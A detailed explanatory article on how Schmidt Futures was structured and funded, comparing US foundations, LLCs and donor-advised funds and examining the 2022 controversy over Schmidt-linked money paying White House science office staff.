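# Schmidt Futures: legal structure, funding and disclosure

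## How wealthy American donors can organise their giving, and what the Schmidts had built by 2016

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy launched Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative, in 2017. A private company, Futures Action Network LLC, ran it, and a family foundation and other Schmidt sources paid for its work. Schmidt Futures itself was not a foundation or any other kind of legal entity. Its form is in dispute because American law requires foundations, but not private companies, to publish their grants. *Risk Capital in Action* (2022), a profile of the couple's giving in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, also notes this difference.

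The dispute depends on the rules for three vehicles that wealthy American donors can use: the private foundation, the limited liability company (LLC) and the donor-advised fund. The Schmidts have used all three.

### Private foundations

A private foundation is a charity usually funded by one family. The donor gets the tax deduction in the year the money goes in, even if the foundation has not yet granted any of it. *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, gives the deduction limits as 30% of the donor's adjusted gross income for cash and 20% for shares and other property that has risen in value. Any excess carries over to later years.

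Congress made the charitable deduction slightly less generous for large donors from 2026, whatever kind of charity they give to. Donors can no longer deduct the part of a year's giving that falls below 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. For people in the top tax bracket, each deducted dollar now saves 35 cents of tax instead of 37 (Kraschel and York, 2025, *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

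In return for the early deduction, the foundation has to keep paying money out. The required payout starts from 5% of the market value of its assets, excluding those it uses directly for charity and after subtracting any debt it took on to buy the rest, according to the IRS's *Minimum investment return*. Grants count towards the 5%, as do reasonable administrative costs and "program-related" investments, which are loans or stakes that serve the charitable purpose, according to the compliance guide PolicyRisk. A foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it doesn't make up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the IRS.

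The payout requirement is more flexible than the penalties suggest. A foundation can set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects and carry any excess payout forward for five years, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), the 30% tax also applies only to money still undistributed at the start of the second year after the year it was required for. A foundation therefore has until the end of 2027 to distribute its minimum for 2026.

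The public can check much of this on Form 990-PF, the foundation's annual tax return, which lists its grants, officers, main contractors and assets. The foundation must keep each return open to inspection for three years. Most charities can withhold their donors' names, but private foundations cannot, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

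A foundation may not intervene in election campaigns, and the tax on lobbying is "so significant that it generally acts as a lobbying prohibition", according to the IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations*. Nonpartisan analysis, study and research are exempt, so foundations can still do a good deal of policy work. They may also invest in for-profit companies, but they face a separate tax if they own too large a share of any one business ("excess business holdings").

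### Philanthropic LLCs

An LLC is an ordinary private company, so a donor who moves money into their own LLC has not made a charitable gift for tax purposes and gets no deduction. The owner gets the deduction later, when the LLC gives money to a charity. The IRS treats a single-owner LLC as part of its owner, so the gift goes on the owner's personal return. An LLC with two or more owners normally counts as a partnership, but a married couple who hold it as community property can choose either treatment.

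Waiting to take the deduction can allow a larger one, because the limit depends on who finally receives the money. The IRS lets donors deduct cash gifts to a public charity, such as a university, up to 60% of their income, twice the limit for gifts to a private foundation. A donor whose fortune is in unsold shares may also have little taxable income to deduct from, and so would lose little by choosing an LLC.

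The LLC has no payout requirement and publishes no return. It can lobby, give to political campaigns and invest for profit, but the owner cannot deduct that spending. Its political giving may still be disclosed, because certain political organisations must report the name of anyone who gives them $200 or more in a year.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the "sponsoring organization". According to the IRS, the sponsor legally controls the money once the donor has paid it in, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on grants and investments. Because the sponsor is a public charity, the donor can deduct cash gifts immediately, up to the higher ceiling of 60% of income. Neither of the other two vehicles offers both an immediate deduction and the higher ceiling.

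Individual accounts in donor-advised funds have no payout rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) reports that payouts averaged 23.8% of the previous year's assets, against about 8% for private foundations, a comparison that defenders of the funds often cite. It also notes that the economist James Andreoni and the lawyer Ray Madoff argued in 2020 that the rate overstates how much reaches charities. The Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* points out that, because the figures cover whole sponsors, they don't distinguish an account that has been dormant for years from one that pays out every month.

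The sponsor files a public return that names the charities it has supported, but it does not have to name its donors or disclose which account funded each grant. It may not take part in election campaigns. As a public charity, it has some freedom to lobby, and donors can recommend grants to charities that lobby. The sponsor can invest an account's assets, but in some cases it faces the same tax on excess business holdings as foundations do.

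Some of these rules are unsettled. In May 2026 the Council on Foundations (2026), a trade association for grantmakers, was still urging the Treasury to finalise its regulations under section 4966, the part of the tax code that penalises improper distributions from donor-advised funds.

### One gift of $10 million in each form

A hypothetical donor has an adjusted gross income of $20 million in 2026, all from salary and interest. She sets aside $10 million in cash for science that year and makes no other gifts. In 2027, she directs $2 million of that money to a university laboratory.

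If she uses a private foundation, the 30% ceiling lets her count $6 million of the gift in 2026. The new floor removes $100,000, so she deducts about $5.9 million, saves about $2.1 million in tax, and carries the rest forward. The foundation must then distribute about $500,000 a year. An outsider can see from its Form 990-PF for 2026 that she gave the $10 million. The 2027 return shows the $2 million grant to the university, any pay to the officers, and the roughly $8 million remaining.

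With an LLC, she deducts nothing in 2026. In 2027 she reports the $2 million gift on her own tax return, which is confidential. The LLC files nothing the public can read, and the university does not have to name its donors, so outsiders learn of the gift only if she or the university announces it. Even then, they cannot tell what happened to the other $8 million, which she can put into a start-up, spend on lobbying or take back.

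A donor-advised fund gives her the largest immediate deduction, about $9.9 million, which saves her nearly $3.5 million in tax. She cannot take the money back. The sponsor's return will list a $2 million grant to the university among the grants from all its accounts, with nothing to connect it to her, so outsiders again depend on an announcement to identify the donor. In 2020, for example, Princeton University disclosed that the Schmidts had given $5 million for a professorship of Indigenous studies through a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable.

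Donors can also combine these vehicles. If the invented foundation grants its $10 million to a donor-advised fund, its Form 990-PF names the fund's sponsor, but public filings don't show where that money goes next. In a 2025 article excerpted on TaxProf Blog, the researcher Helen Flannery calls this a logical route for a foundation donor who wants to support politically engaged charities anonymously. She found that sponsors with more foundation money also give significantly more to political organisations. This correlation across sponsors is suggestive, but it can't establish why any one donor chose the route.

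### The disregarded entity

Whether an LLC's spending becomes public depends largely on who owns it. US tax law normally treats an LLC with a single owner as a "disregarded entity", meaning that the company and its owner are one taxpayer for income tax. A person who owns an LLC reports its activity on a private tax return, but a private foundation must report it on a return that is public.

The IRS's *Instructions for Limited Liability Company Reference Guide Sheet* describes the second case, in which a charity is the LLC's only owner and the LLC is a disregarded entity for tax purposes. The LLC shares the charity's tax exemption and files no income tax or information return. The charity must report the LLC's operations and finances as its own. The LLC can handle payroll taxes in its own name, and under state law it generally shields the charity from its liabilities. The LLC stops being a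 disregarded entity if it takes on a second owner or elects to be treated as separate from the charity.

When a foundation works through an LLC it owns, the LLC's activities count as the foundation's, so the limits on foundations, including those on lobbying, apply to the LLC too. The foundation files a single return with combined totals for the whole group, so outsiders may struggle to work out what any one LLC cost. Since 2012, donors have been able to deduct gifts made directly to such an LLC just as they would gifts to the parent charity, according to Mondaq's *IRS allows charitable contributions to disregarded entities*.

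### Self-dealing and the exception for personal services

A family that owns both a foundation and a company cannot freely move money from the first to the second. Section 4941 of the tax code puts an excise tax on "self-dealing" between a private foundation and a "disqualified person", a class that includes substantial donors, the foundation's managers, and firms in which such people hold more than 35%. The IRS's *IRC Section 4941(d)(2)(E)* lists the acts that count:

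- selling, exchanging or leasing property;
- lending money;
- supplying goods, services or facilities;
- paying compensation or expenses;
- letting a disqualified person use or benefit from the foundation's income or assets;
- agreeing to pay a government official.

Under an exception for "personal services", a foundation may pay a disqualified person for services that are reasonable and necessary to its charitable purpose, as long as the pay is not excessive. Pay is excessive if it is more than similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. The exception does not apply to government officials.

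The regulations give examples of what counts as a personal service. A law firm may charge a foundation for legal work even if two of its partners are the foundation's trustees and are entitled to more than 35% of its profits. A manager who runs an investment business may charge the foundation for looking after its portfolio. But a donor who owns a microscope factory may not sell the foundation 100 microscopes, because manufacturing goods is not a personal service.

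Courts have read the exception narrowly. In *Madden v. Commissioner* (1997), the Tax Court limited it to work that is essentially professional and managerial, which excluded cleaning, maintenance and security. The court rejected a disqualified person's argument that the exception covered any service that helped a foundation do its work, because that reading would have made the ban on supplying services meaningless. In an earlier case, over the Kermit Fischer Foundation, the same court found a trustee's pay excessive. The foundation had paid him irregularly, apparently according to his need for cash, and his total pay was more than 47 times what it gave to charity.

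Advice on which scientists to fund seems much more like legal or investment advice than like cleaning, so a donor's private company can probably charge the donor's foundation a market rate for it. The same reasoning would not cover renting the foundation an office.

### The Schmidts' vehicles before 2017

The couple began with a conventional private foundation, the Schmidt Family Foundation, which they set up in Palo Alto, California, in 2006, two years after Google went public. Its main grant programme, the 11th Hour Project, funds work on renewable energy, clean water and food, and a second programme invests in ocean technology. By 2007 the foundation also had a wholly owned subsidiary, ReMain Nantucket, which works on the economy and environment of a town in Massachusetts. The foundation held $2.2 billion by 2022, according to *Risk Capital in Action*.

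The Schmidt Ocean Institute followed in 2009. It runs research ships and offers scientists time aboard at no cost. It is legally an operating foundation, a private foundation that mainly carries out its own programmes instead of funding other people's. Donors to an operating foundation get the same deduction limits as donors to a public charity, and the IRS exempts qualifying operating foundations from the tax that enforces the payout rule.

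The third vehicle, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation ("the Fund"), later became a main source of money for Schmidt Futures. *Risk Capital in Action* dates it to 2014, but *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, its entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns, has a first return for 2013. That return lists $279.1 million in contributions and $316.2 million in total assets at the end of the year. The Fund reported no charitable disbursements in 2013, which may be why the press dates it to 2014.

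| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $279.1 million | $0 | $316.2 million |
| 2014 | $0 | $3.1 million | $321.3 million |
| 2015 | $0 | $13.6 million | $304.8 million |

The Fund could lawfully disburse nothing in its first year because the payout rule allows an extra year. It disbursed $3.1 million in 2014, about 1% of its assets, but had until the end of 2015 to meet its minimum for 2014. Over the two years it disbursed $16.7 million, slightly more than 5% of its assets at the end of 2014. This is only a rough check, because the legal minimum depends on market values and several adjustments, and the Fund may also have owed something for 2013.

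The database has the Fund's 2016 return as a document, without extracted totals. In the three years before 2016, the Fund reported no pay to its officers. The 2014 return lists three officers: Eric Schmidt, Wendy Schmidt and Amber Caska, who was both secretary and treasurer.

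## 2017 to 2021: a private company advises and several sources pay

### A name, an operator and several payers

Because Schmidt Futures was not a legal entity, it could not hire anyone, sign a contract or make a grant, and had to rely on Futures Action Network LLC and its funders. According to *Risk Capital in Action*, which quoted the initiative's FAQ page in March 2022, the money came from "a variety of Schmidt funding mechanisms", including the Fund. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of the Schmidts, cites the January 2023 version of the same page and calls the LLC a for-profit firm.

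In this arrangement, people working under the Schmidt Futures name chose projects and recommended them to a body that could pay. Money for a university laboratory could come from the Fund or a donor-advised account at Schwab Charitable, while money for a stake in a start-up could come from outside any charity. Each payer followed its own disclosure rules, so two similar projects that Schmidt Futures picked in the same month could leave very different public records.

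The FAQ page also said that Schmidt Futures mixed charitable and non-charitable money because doing so "gives us the freedom to focus on sourcing the best projects". Staff could look for good work first and decide afterwards which kind of money suited it. The couple's 2019 press release, Schmidt Ocean Institute's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment*, lists investments and start-up activity alongside gifts and grants as the initiative's tools. A later version of the FAQ page, Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions*, confirms that "non-charitable capital" paid for some of its past activities.

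The reason is fair but explains less than it seems to, because a private foundation can also fund companies if it takes responsibility for how they spend the money. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022), its return for 2021, lists $1,130,500 to a company called Entos for a chemical discovery platform and $250,000 to another, Checkr, for expunging criminal records. The Schmidts needed non-charitable money only for what a foundation cannot do, such as lobbying, or can do only within limits, such as owning a large share of a business. Nobody has to publish how much of that money Schmidt Futures used, and the amount is unknown.

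In 2018, the first full year, the Fund paid some of the staff itself. Its return for that year, as extracted by ProPublica, lists $283,250 in pay for Thomas Kalil, the chief innovation officer, and smaller sums for two other programme staff. The 2019 return does not list any of the three, but Kalil was still Schmidt Futures' chief innovation officer around the start of 2020, according to InfluenceWatch. Someone else was presumably paying him by then, most likely Futures Action Network.

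### "By recommendation of"

Scientific papers reflect the split between adviser and payer. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), three authors thank Eric and Wendy Schmidt for money they received through M²LInES, a climate-modelling project, "by recommendation of the Schmidt Futures program". The same phrase appears in *From Data to Software to Science with the Rubin Observatory LSST* (2022), a white paper on astronomy software, and in *ClimSim-Online* (2023), which presents a dataset for climate modelling. The funder probably supplied the wording, since scientists in different fields are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

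The phrase names the donors and the adviser but not the payer. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, used a fuller version when it announced a gift in 2021, saying that the money would come from the Schwab Charitable Fund, through the couple's generosity and "at the recommendation of Schmidt Futures". Princeton described its 2020 gift in much the same way, but named the Schmidt Family Foundation as the adviser.

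Such an acknowledgement fits a grant from a donor-advised fund and a foundation grant equally well. Donors to a donor-advised fund can only recommend grants, but the Fund, a foundation, also paid Futures Action Network for advice on grants.

The Fund's 2021 return doesn't show who paid for the work in these papers. It lists only one grant for M²LInES, $117,481 to the French national research centre, CNRS, and none to an American university for the project. It also lists $25,000 to LSST Inc, a nonprofit linked to the Rubin Observatory, for an "open, scalable system for science". Any other Schmidt money for the two projects came in a different year or from a different payer.

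### What the Fund bought from the Schmidts' companies

Futures Action Network was the Fund's best-paid contractor in 2021, receiving $11,036,128 as "grant advisor". Hillspire, the Schmidts' family office, was second. It is a private company that manages the family's money and affairs, and the Fund paid it $2,353,580 for legal, IT, investment, accounting and other professional services. Both companies gave the same Palo Alto address as the Fund.

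The Fund spent far less on its own people, with about $1.0 million going to officers and $1.3 million to other staff. More than half of the officers' pay, $580,800, went to Eric Braverman, a director listed as working 40 hours a week. InfluenceWatch names Braverman as chief executive of Schmidt Futures in December 2022. If he already held that job in 2021, he was running Schmidt Futures while serving as a director of the foundation that paid its operator.

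Such payments are lawful if they fall under the personal-services exception to the self-dealing rule. The Fund reported that it had exchanged goods, services or facilities with disqualified persons and paid them compensation or expenses, and that every such transaction qualified for an exception. The form doesn't require filers to name the people or companies involved. Braverman's salary alone would have required a "yes" on compensation, so the answers don't establish how the Fund classified Futures Action Network.

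An outsider also can't easily judge whether $11.0 million was a reasonable price. It comes to 31 cents for every dollar the Fund paid in grants, which looks expensive for advice on grants alone. But the company may also have worked on programmes that the Fund ran itself, the four largest of which cost $14.8 million. Futures Action Network publishes no accounts, so the public can see what one client paid it but not its total income, its staff costs or what it did for the money.

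Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) presents Rise, the International Strategy Forum and Convergent Research as the initiative's own work, but the Fund reported all three on its return among its direct charitable activities.

| Programme | What it does | The Fund's direct spending, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Finds and supports talented people from the ages of 15 to 17 | $10,386,410 |
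| International Strategy Forum | Brings together young strategists and technologists | $1,326,160 |
| Convergent Research | Sets up focused research organisations to fill gaps in science | $1,017,612 |

The fourth large activity, which cost $2,046,073, was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies how artificial intelligence will affect American competitiveness. The Fund already held some of these projects in companies of its own. In its return, the Fund also directs applicants for Rise to "Schmidt Futures" at the Fund's address. A reader who knew to look up the Fund could therefore trace much of Schmidt Futures' work, although the initiative's name doesn't point to the Fund.

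### The payout sum for 2021

The Fund received $359.5 million in contributions in 2021 and paid $35.7 million in grants, about a tenth as much. It still met its payout requirement, because the requirement is based on a foundation's average investments over the year, not on recent contributions.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average investment assets during 2021 | $1,270,370,199 |
| Less 1.5%, which the rules treat as cash held for charitable work | $19,055,553 |
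| Base for the calculation | $1,251,314,646 |
| 5% of the base | $62,565,732 |
| Less taxes on the Fund's income | $1,351,710 |
| Plus earlier grants that came back | $26,057 |
| Amount due | $61,240,079 |
| Amount distributed | $62,542,310 |
| Surplus | $1,302,231 |

Averaging made the first year's requirement much smaller, because shares that arrive late in the year barely affect the average. The Fund ended the year with $1,715.6 million in assets, and 5% of that would have been about $86 million.

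Grants covered 58% of the amount due. The Fund also counted $24.5 million in operating and administrative costs, $2.2 million for assets for direct use in its charitable work, and a programme-related investment of $55,866. Operating and administrative costs can include advisers' fees, so some of what the Fund paid the Schmidts' own companies may have counted towards the amount due. The form totals expenses by type and does not show how much of any one contractor's fee counted.

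The Fund could have met its 2021 payout requirement by distributing only about $452,000, because it had distributed more than required in 2019 and 2020 and carried forward a surplus of $60.8 million. Instead, it distributed more than the full requirement without using that credit, and carried a surplus of $62.1 million into 2022. The payout rule therefore can't explain why the Fund spent what it did in 2021.

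### The announced gifts

The Schmidts' best-known gifts of the period are hard to find in the return.

| Announced gift | Stated source of the money | What the Fund's 2021 return shows |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for talent, 2019 | The couple, across several of their initiatives | Spending on Rise and other talent programmes |
| $150 million to the Broad Institute, March 2021 | Schwab Charitable | No grant to the institute |
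| $15.3 million to Yale, December 2021 | Schwab Charitable | $100,000 connected with a student competition |

The talent commitment is the hardest to check. The press release promised the money to the family's existing initiatives as a group, with Rise as the "anchor", and gave no schedule. By March 2022, *Risk Capital in Action* could not determine how much the couple had paid out.

The Fund's return for one year lists some of the spending that may count towards the $1 billion commitment. The Fund spent money directly on Rise and the International Strategy Forum, and paid the Rhodes Trust in Oxford $1.3 million for Rise and $7.1 million for the Schmidt Science Fellows, a postdoctoral programme. It also made ten awards of $50,000 to Israeli women scientists. Together these come to about $20.6 million. At that rate the commitment would take nearly half a century to fulfil, but one foundation's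 spending in one year is a poor guide. In 2019 alone, the Fund gave the Rhodes Trust $30 million. The science fellowships also began before the pledge, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether continuing them counts towards it.

The Broad gift created the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center, which brings together biology and machine learning. The Broad Institute, where Eric Schmidt sat on the board, called it Schmidt Futures' largest gift to date. The Fund could not have paid it in 2020, when its charitable disbursements totaled $50.1 million, or in 2021, when its grant list doesn't include the institute. Its disbursements rose to $160.4 million in 2022, enough to cover the gift, but GrantExec, a commercial grants database, lists a total of $81.7 million in grants, the largest being $12.5 million to the Rhodes Trust. GrantExec labels these figures 2023, but the assets it gives match the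 2022 return.

These totals rule out the Fund as the source of a single $150 million payment in 2020 or 2022, though it could have paid a small instalment in either year. This is consistent with the Broad Institute's statement that the money would come from Schwab Charitable. It is less clear when the money arrived, because the announcement used the future tense and the institute's *Data sciences and data engineering* page calls the gift an "endowment commitment".

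The gift to Yale paid for a programme on artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and "national power". In Fortune (2022), a scholar affiliated with the university criticised it for accepting the gift and wrote that tech money already had an outsized role. *Risk Capital in Action* reports that the $15.3 million came from Schwab Charitable through Schmidt Futures. The Fund's return lists only a $50,000 grant to Yale and two student scholarships of $25,000 each. Someone who checked only the return could easily conclude that the Schmidts gave the university just $100,000 that year.

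The money at Schwab Charitable probably did not come from the Fund in 2021 either. The Fund reported making no distribution that year to a donor-advised fund over which it or its insiders had advisory privileges. The couple may have put money in the account in an earlier year or given to it directly.

The Fund's 2021 list shows no direct grant to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that placed fellows in federal agencies with support from Schmidt Futures and others. Another Schmidt source could have paid the federation that year. The Fund could also have made a grant in 2020 or 2022, since its totals for those years are large enough to include one of ordinary size.

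The foundation's public return does list $3 million for America's Frontier Fund, an investment venture focused on technologies of national importance. The listed recipient is New Venture Fund, a public charity that houses other groups' projects. America's Frontier Fund appears only in the column for the grant's purpose, so a search for it by recipient would miss the grant.

### Pledged, contributed and paid

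Reports of the Schmidts' giving use three measures. A pledge is a promise of future money, such as the $1 billion for talent. A contribution is money the couple put into one of their own charitable vehicles. A grant paid is money that one of those vehicles has paid out for someone else's work.

*Risk Capital in Action* cites a Chronicle of Philanthropy count that puts the couple's 2021 contributions at $382.8 million, the twelfth-largest total among American donors. The Fund received $358.5 million of this, the Schmidt Ocean Institute $22 million and the Schmidt Family Foundation $2.3 million. The Fund's return gives a slightly higher figure, $359.5 million. It also shows $1 million in donor-restricted assets that the Fund did not have a year earlier, so a gift from another donor may explain the difference.

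In 2021, the Fund took in ten times what it granted, while the Schmidt Family Foundation received $2.3 million and awarded $95 million. As a measure of how much reached charities that year, the Chronicle's figure therefore badly overstates the Fund's part and understates the family foundation's.

A couple's public pledge does not appear in the tax filings until one of their foundations approves a particular grant. A foundation must list the grants it has approved for future payment, and the Fund's list totaled $1,765,000 at the end of 2021.

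Adding the measures would count the same money more than once. If the Schmidts had put $150 million into Schwab Charitable in 2019 and the account had paid it to the Broad Institute in 2022, the money would be counted as a contribution in 2019, a pledge in 2021 and a grant in 2022.

To avoid the problem, Forbes counts only money that has left a billionaire's foundations. On that basis, it estimated that Eric Schmidt had given away between 1% and 4.99% of his wealth, which is very roughly $270 million to $1.35 billion of a fortune of about $27 billion. At around the same time, the family foundation and the Fund together held about $3.9 billion from the couple's contributions and the investment growth on them. That money legally belonged to charities, but no outside organisation had yet received it.

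## 2022 and 2023: the dispute over federal staff and the case against philanthropic LLCs

On 28 March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of at least two staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ("the science office"), which advises the president. One was Marc Aidinoff, by then the office's chief of staff.

Winters (2022), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, summarised the article that week in *Playing Both Sides*. According to the summary, the office's legal team had urged another member of staff to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Two more officials still worked part-time at the Broad Institute. Eric Schmidt chaired its board, and Eric Lander, the science office's former director, had once run it.

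The ethical objections came from inside the office. According to The Daily Beast, its former general counsel, Rachel Wallace, told Politico that the legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures" and worried about the influence this gave the organisation. Wallace filed a whistleblower complaint that March. She also had a separate grievance against Lander. AIP's *The Week of February 7, 2022* (2022) reports that he had demoted her and that a White House investigation had found him to be a bully. Her account of the office therefore calls for some care, but Schmidt Futures itself acknowledged the funding.

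### How a donor can pay for federal staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets universities, nonprofits and some other bodies lend staff to federal agencies. Congress passed it in 1970 mainly to strengthen state and local governments, and early assignments mostly sent federal staff to them. Within about five years, agencies had begun using it to bring people in. A borrowed employee works for the agency but stays employed by the home organisation, which may pay the whole salary. The online Code of Federal Regulations limits an initial assignment to two years.

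For-profit companies can't take part in the IPA programme. A body that is not a university, a government or a federally funded research centre must show the agency a nonprofit statement from the IRS and evidence that one of its principal functions is advice, research, education or similar services for governments or universities. Futures Action Network, a private company, was therefore ineligible. In a 2019 interview, Thomas Kalil of Schmidt Futures mentioned the ban on companies and called the programme "very underappreciated". The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, quotes the interview in its December 2022 report, *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*.

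Schmidt Futures and other donors gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, which paid the fellows' salaries while they worked at federal agencies. The federation could do this because it was a nonprofit, whereas Schmidt Futures was a company and could not. The federation ran the placements through the "Talent Hub" of its Day One Project, a programme that develops policy proposals and had set out to help the incoming Biden administration.

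Aidinoff's fellowship lasted six weeks, according to Senator Charles Grassley (2023), an Iowa Republican who later looked into the arrangement and cited the March article. It ended when Aidinoff became acting chief of staff, so the federation was not paying the chief of staff's salary, although some of the coverage implied that it was.

The outside funding was lawful. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford law article, explains that federal employees generally may not take a salary for their government work from anyone but the government. But the Office of Government Ethics accepts IPA salaries because the act provides for sharing the cost.

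The science office also used the programme heavily. It listed 32 IPA assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, at least half of them from organisations other than universities. In 2020, under President Trump, it had reported four IPA staff, but that figure covers staff in a single year, while the 32 includes everyone who joined during a 19-month period. An October 2022 staff list had 136 names, while the office reported 46 full-time equivalent posts for the 2023 budget year.

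The law on conflicts of interest is less reassuring. Its main rule bars a borrowed employee from working on a specific matter in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest, so a fellow from the federation could not help decide on a grant to the federation. But the rule, as Cui and colleagues describe it, does not mention the interests of the home organisation's donors, and exempts broad policy questions that affect large and varied groups. It would probably allow a fellow to help write a national strategy for artificial intelligence, even if one of the federation's donors had a fortune in AI companies.

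Schmidt did have such investments. Winters lists stakes in Abacus.AI, Sandbox AQ, the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, and Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military. Wallace's concern was therefore reasonable even if everyone involved obeyed the law.

### Schmidt Futures' reply

Schmidt Futures responded on the day the article appeared. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) called the science office "chronically underfunded" and said the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff agencies for over 25 years. It also quoted the 1976 law that created the office and encourages its director to use the services and personnel of private organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* supports the general point that the office has long relied on borrowed staff and fellows to grow beyond what Congress pays for.

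Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 organisations or initiatives that contributed to the fellowship fund, and that a neutral party administered the money according to agencies' needs. It also said it had no control over the appointments, policies or agencies that the money supported.

A fund with 20 donors can still get most of its money from one of them, and Schmidt Futures did not disclose any contribution amounts.

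Calling the federation "neutral" is generous, because its board chairman, Gilman Louie, had close working ties to Schmidt. Louie had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government body that Schmidt chaired. He was also leading America's Frontier Fund, the investment venture that the Fund had supported in 2021. These ties do not establish that either man chose any of the fellows.

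The claim about appointments is the most important and the hardest to check. Politico's March article described "the science office’s efforts to arrange for Schmidt Futures to pay the salaries" of the director's staff. The ethics group Protect the Public's Trust quoted this passage in its *FOIA Request* (2022) for the office's records. If officials were seeking Schmidt money for particular people, the fund was not simply a neutral pool. But the passage also helps Schmidt Futures' case, because it describes the office seeking a donor to pay staff it had chosen, rather than a donor trying to place its own people there.

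### The count of 24 fellows

In December 2022 the Tech Transparency Project argued that the science office was a small part of a larger pattern. It counted at least 24 fellows whom the federation had placed in government departments, including Energy, Education, Agriculture and Transportation. The total seems to combine 22 people on the federation's current online list with two whose names had disappeared from it.

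All 24 were the federation's fellows, and the evidence ties only a few of them to Schmidt. One was an associate product manager at Schmidt Futures while serving at the General Services Administration. Another, at the Department of Education, advised Schmidt Futures and appeared elsewhere as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". A third had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship. The two people at the science office bring the total to about five. The "Schmidt Impact Fellow" title suggests that the federation or the fellow connected some posts with one donor, which is somewhat at odds with the description of a common pool.

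The Tech Transparency Project also thought Schmidt Futures had understated its role. It cited a magazine article that said Schmidt Futures "led" the effort to establish the Day One Project, and the federation's 2021 annual report, which listed Schmidt Futures first among its funders. Kalil and a colleague, Kumar Garg, spoke at the project's launch. This is good evidence that Schmidt Futures influenced the project, but it doesn't contradict the organization's reply, which was that it was one of 20 contributors to the fund for fellowships. The watchdog's quotation replaced "the fund" with "[Day One Project]".

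The watchdog's case about Schmidt's motive is weaker. It wrote that he had put allies in positions to advance his financial interests, and as evidence it matched the fellows' posts with his investments. For example, the federation had placed at least six fellows at the Department of Energy to work on clean energy, and Schmidt had invested in clean-energy start-ups. But his holdings were so broad that almost any science or technology post would overlap with one of them. The watchdog did not identify a decision by any fellow that benefited a Schmidt company.

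It also suspected concealment, because the Schmidt Futures employee's name disappeared from the federation's website between 23 and 29 March 2022, around the time of the Politico article. The timing is suspicious, but the second name, removed that summer, belonged to someone with no known link to Schmidt, so the federation may just have been updating the page.

Who paid the federation remains unclear. The watchdog attributed this to Schmidt Futures' legal form, writing that, as a for-profit, it had no duty to disclose its grantees to the IRS. That is true of money from the company, but the Fund had to disclose its grants, and its 2021 return lists none made directly to the federation. Commentators also described the funder differently. The Daily Beast called Schmidt Futures a charity, Protect the Public's Trust attributed the money to "the Schmidt Foundation", and Grassley wrote of Schmidt's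 "company".

If the money had come from a foundation grant, the foundation's tax return would have disclosed the payer and the amount. It would not necessarily have named the fellows, because a return lists the organisation that receives a grant, not the people whose salaries the grant covers.

### The requests for records

The agreements between the agencies and the federation are government records and could contain answers to more of these questions. Protect the Public's Trust asked the science office in April 2022 for its communications with more than 20 organisations, including Schmidt Futures. The office replied within four days that the main part of the request was too broad, and the correspondence became an exhibit in a lawsuit that December. The office released its list of 32 IPA assignments in August 2022, ten days after someone made a narrower request for it.

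Grassley wrote to the science office's new director, Arati Prabhakar, on 10 January 2023. His letter asked for:

- the names and duties of everyone working there under the IPA since the start of the Biden administration, and of those whom the federation paid;
- the agreements that set out each person's goals, supervision, pay and ethics obligations;
- all records that mentioned the federation, Schmidt, Schmidt Futures or its operator, which he called "Future Action Network";
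- the office's communications with those organisations;
- its procedure for vetting IPA candidates for conflicts of interest.

Grassley gave the office two weeks to reply. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reported in its newsletter item *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows* that he had sent letters to ten agencies and offices in all. It doubted that the inquiry would make progress, because Democrats controlled the Senate. None of the ten appears to have published a reply.

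In 2024 Cui and colleagues still found "little to no transparency" about who serves under the IPA and on what terms. Until 1996, agencies had to send every agreement to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. Cui and colleagues recommend an annual public report giving the number of borrowed staff, the average share of costs that agencies pay, and the name, home organisation and pay arrangements of those in senior roles. This would help, but a report that listed only the home organisation would not identify the federation's donors.

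The personal ties have lasted. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced that Garg, who now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, would succeed Louie as interim chair in January 2027. This later appointment can't establish who controlled the fellowships in 2021.

### The argument over philanthropic LLCs

The confusion over who was paying is an example of what critics dislike about philanthropic LLCs. In *The Rise of Philanthropy LLCs and the Erosion of the Bargain*, the law professors Brakman Reiser and Dean (2023) trace the problem to the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Many lawmakers and commentators had distrusted permanent foundations since the start of the twentieth century. Congress let foundations keep their independence and fairly generous tax treatment, but in return it required them to pay out money, report their activities publicly and stay out of most politics and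 business dealings. Donors also could not take back what they had given to a foundation.

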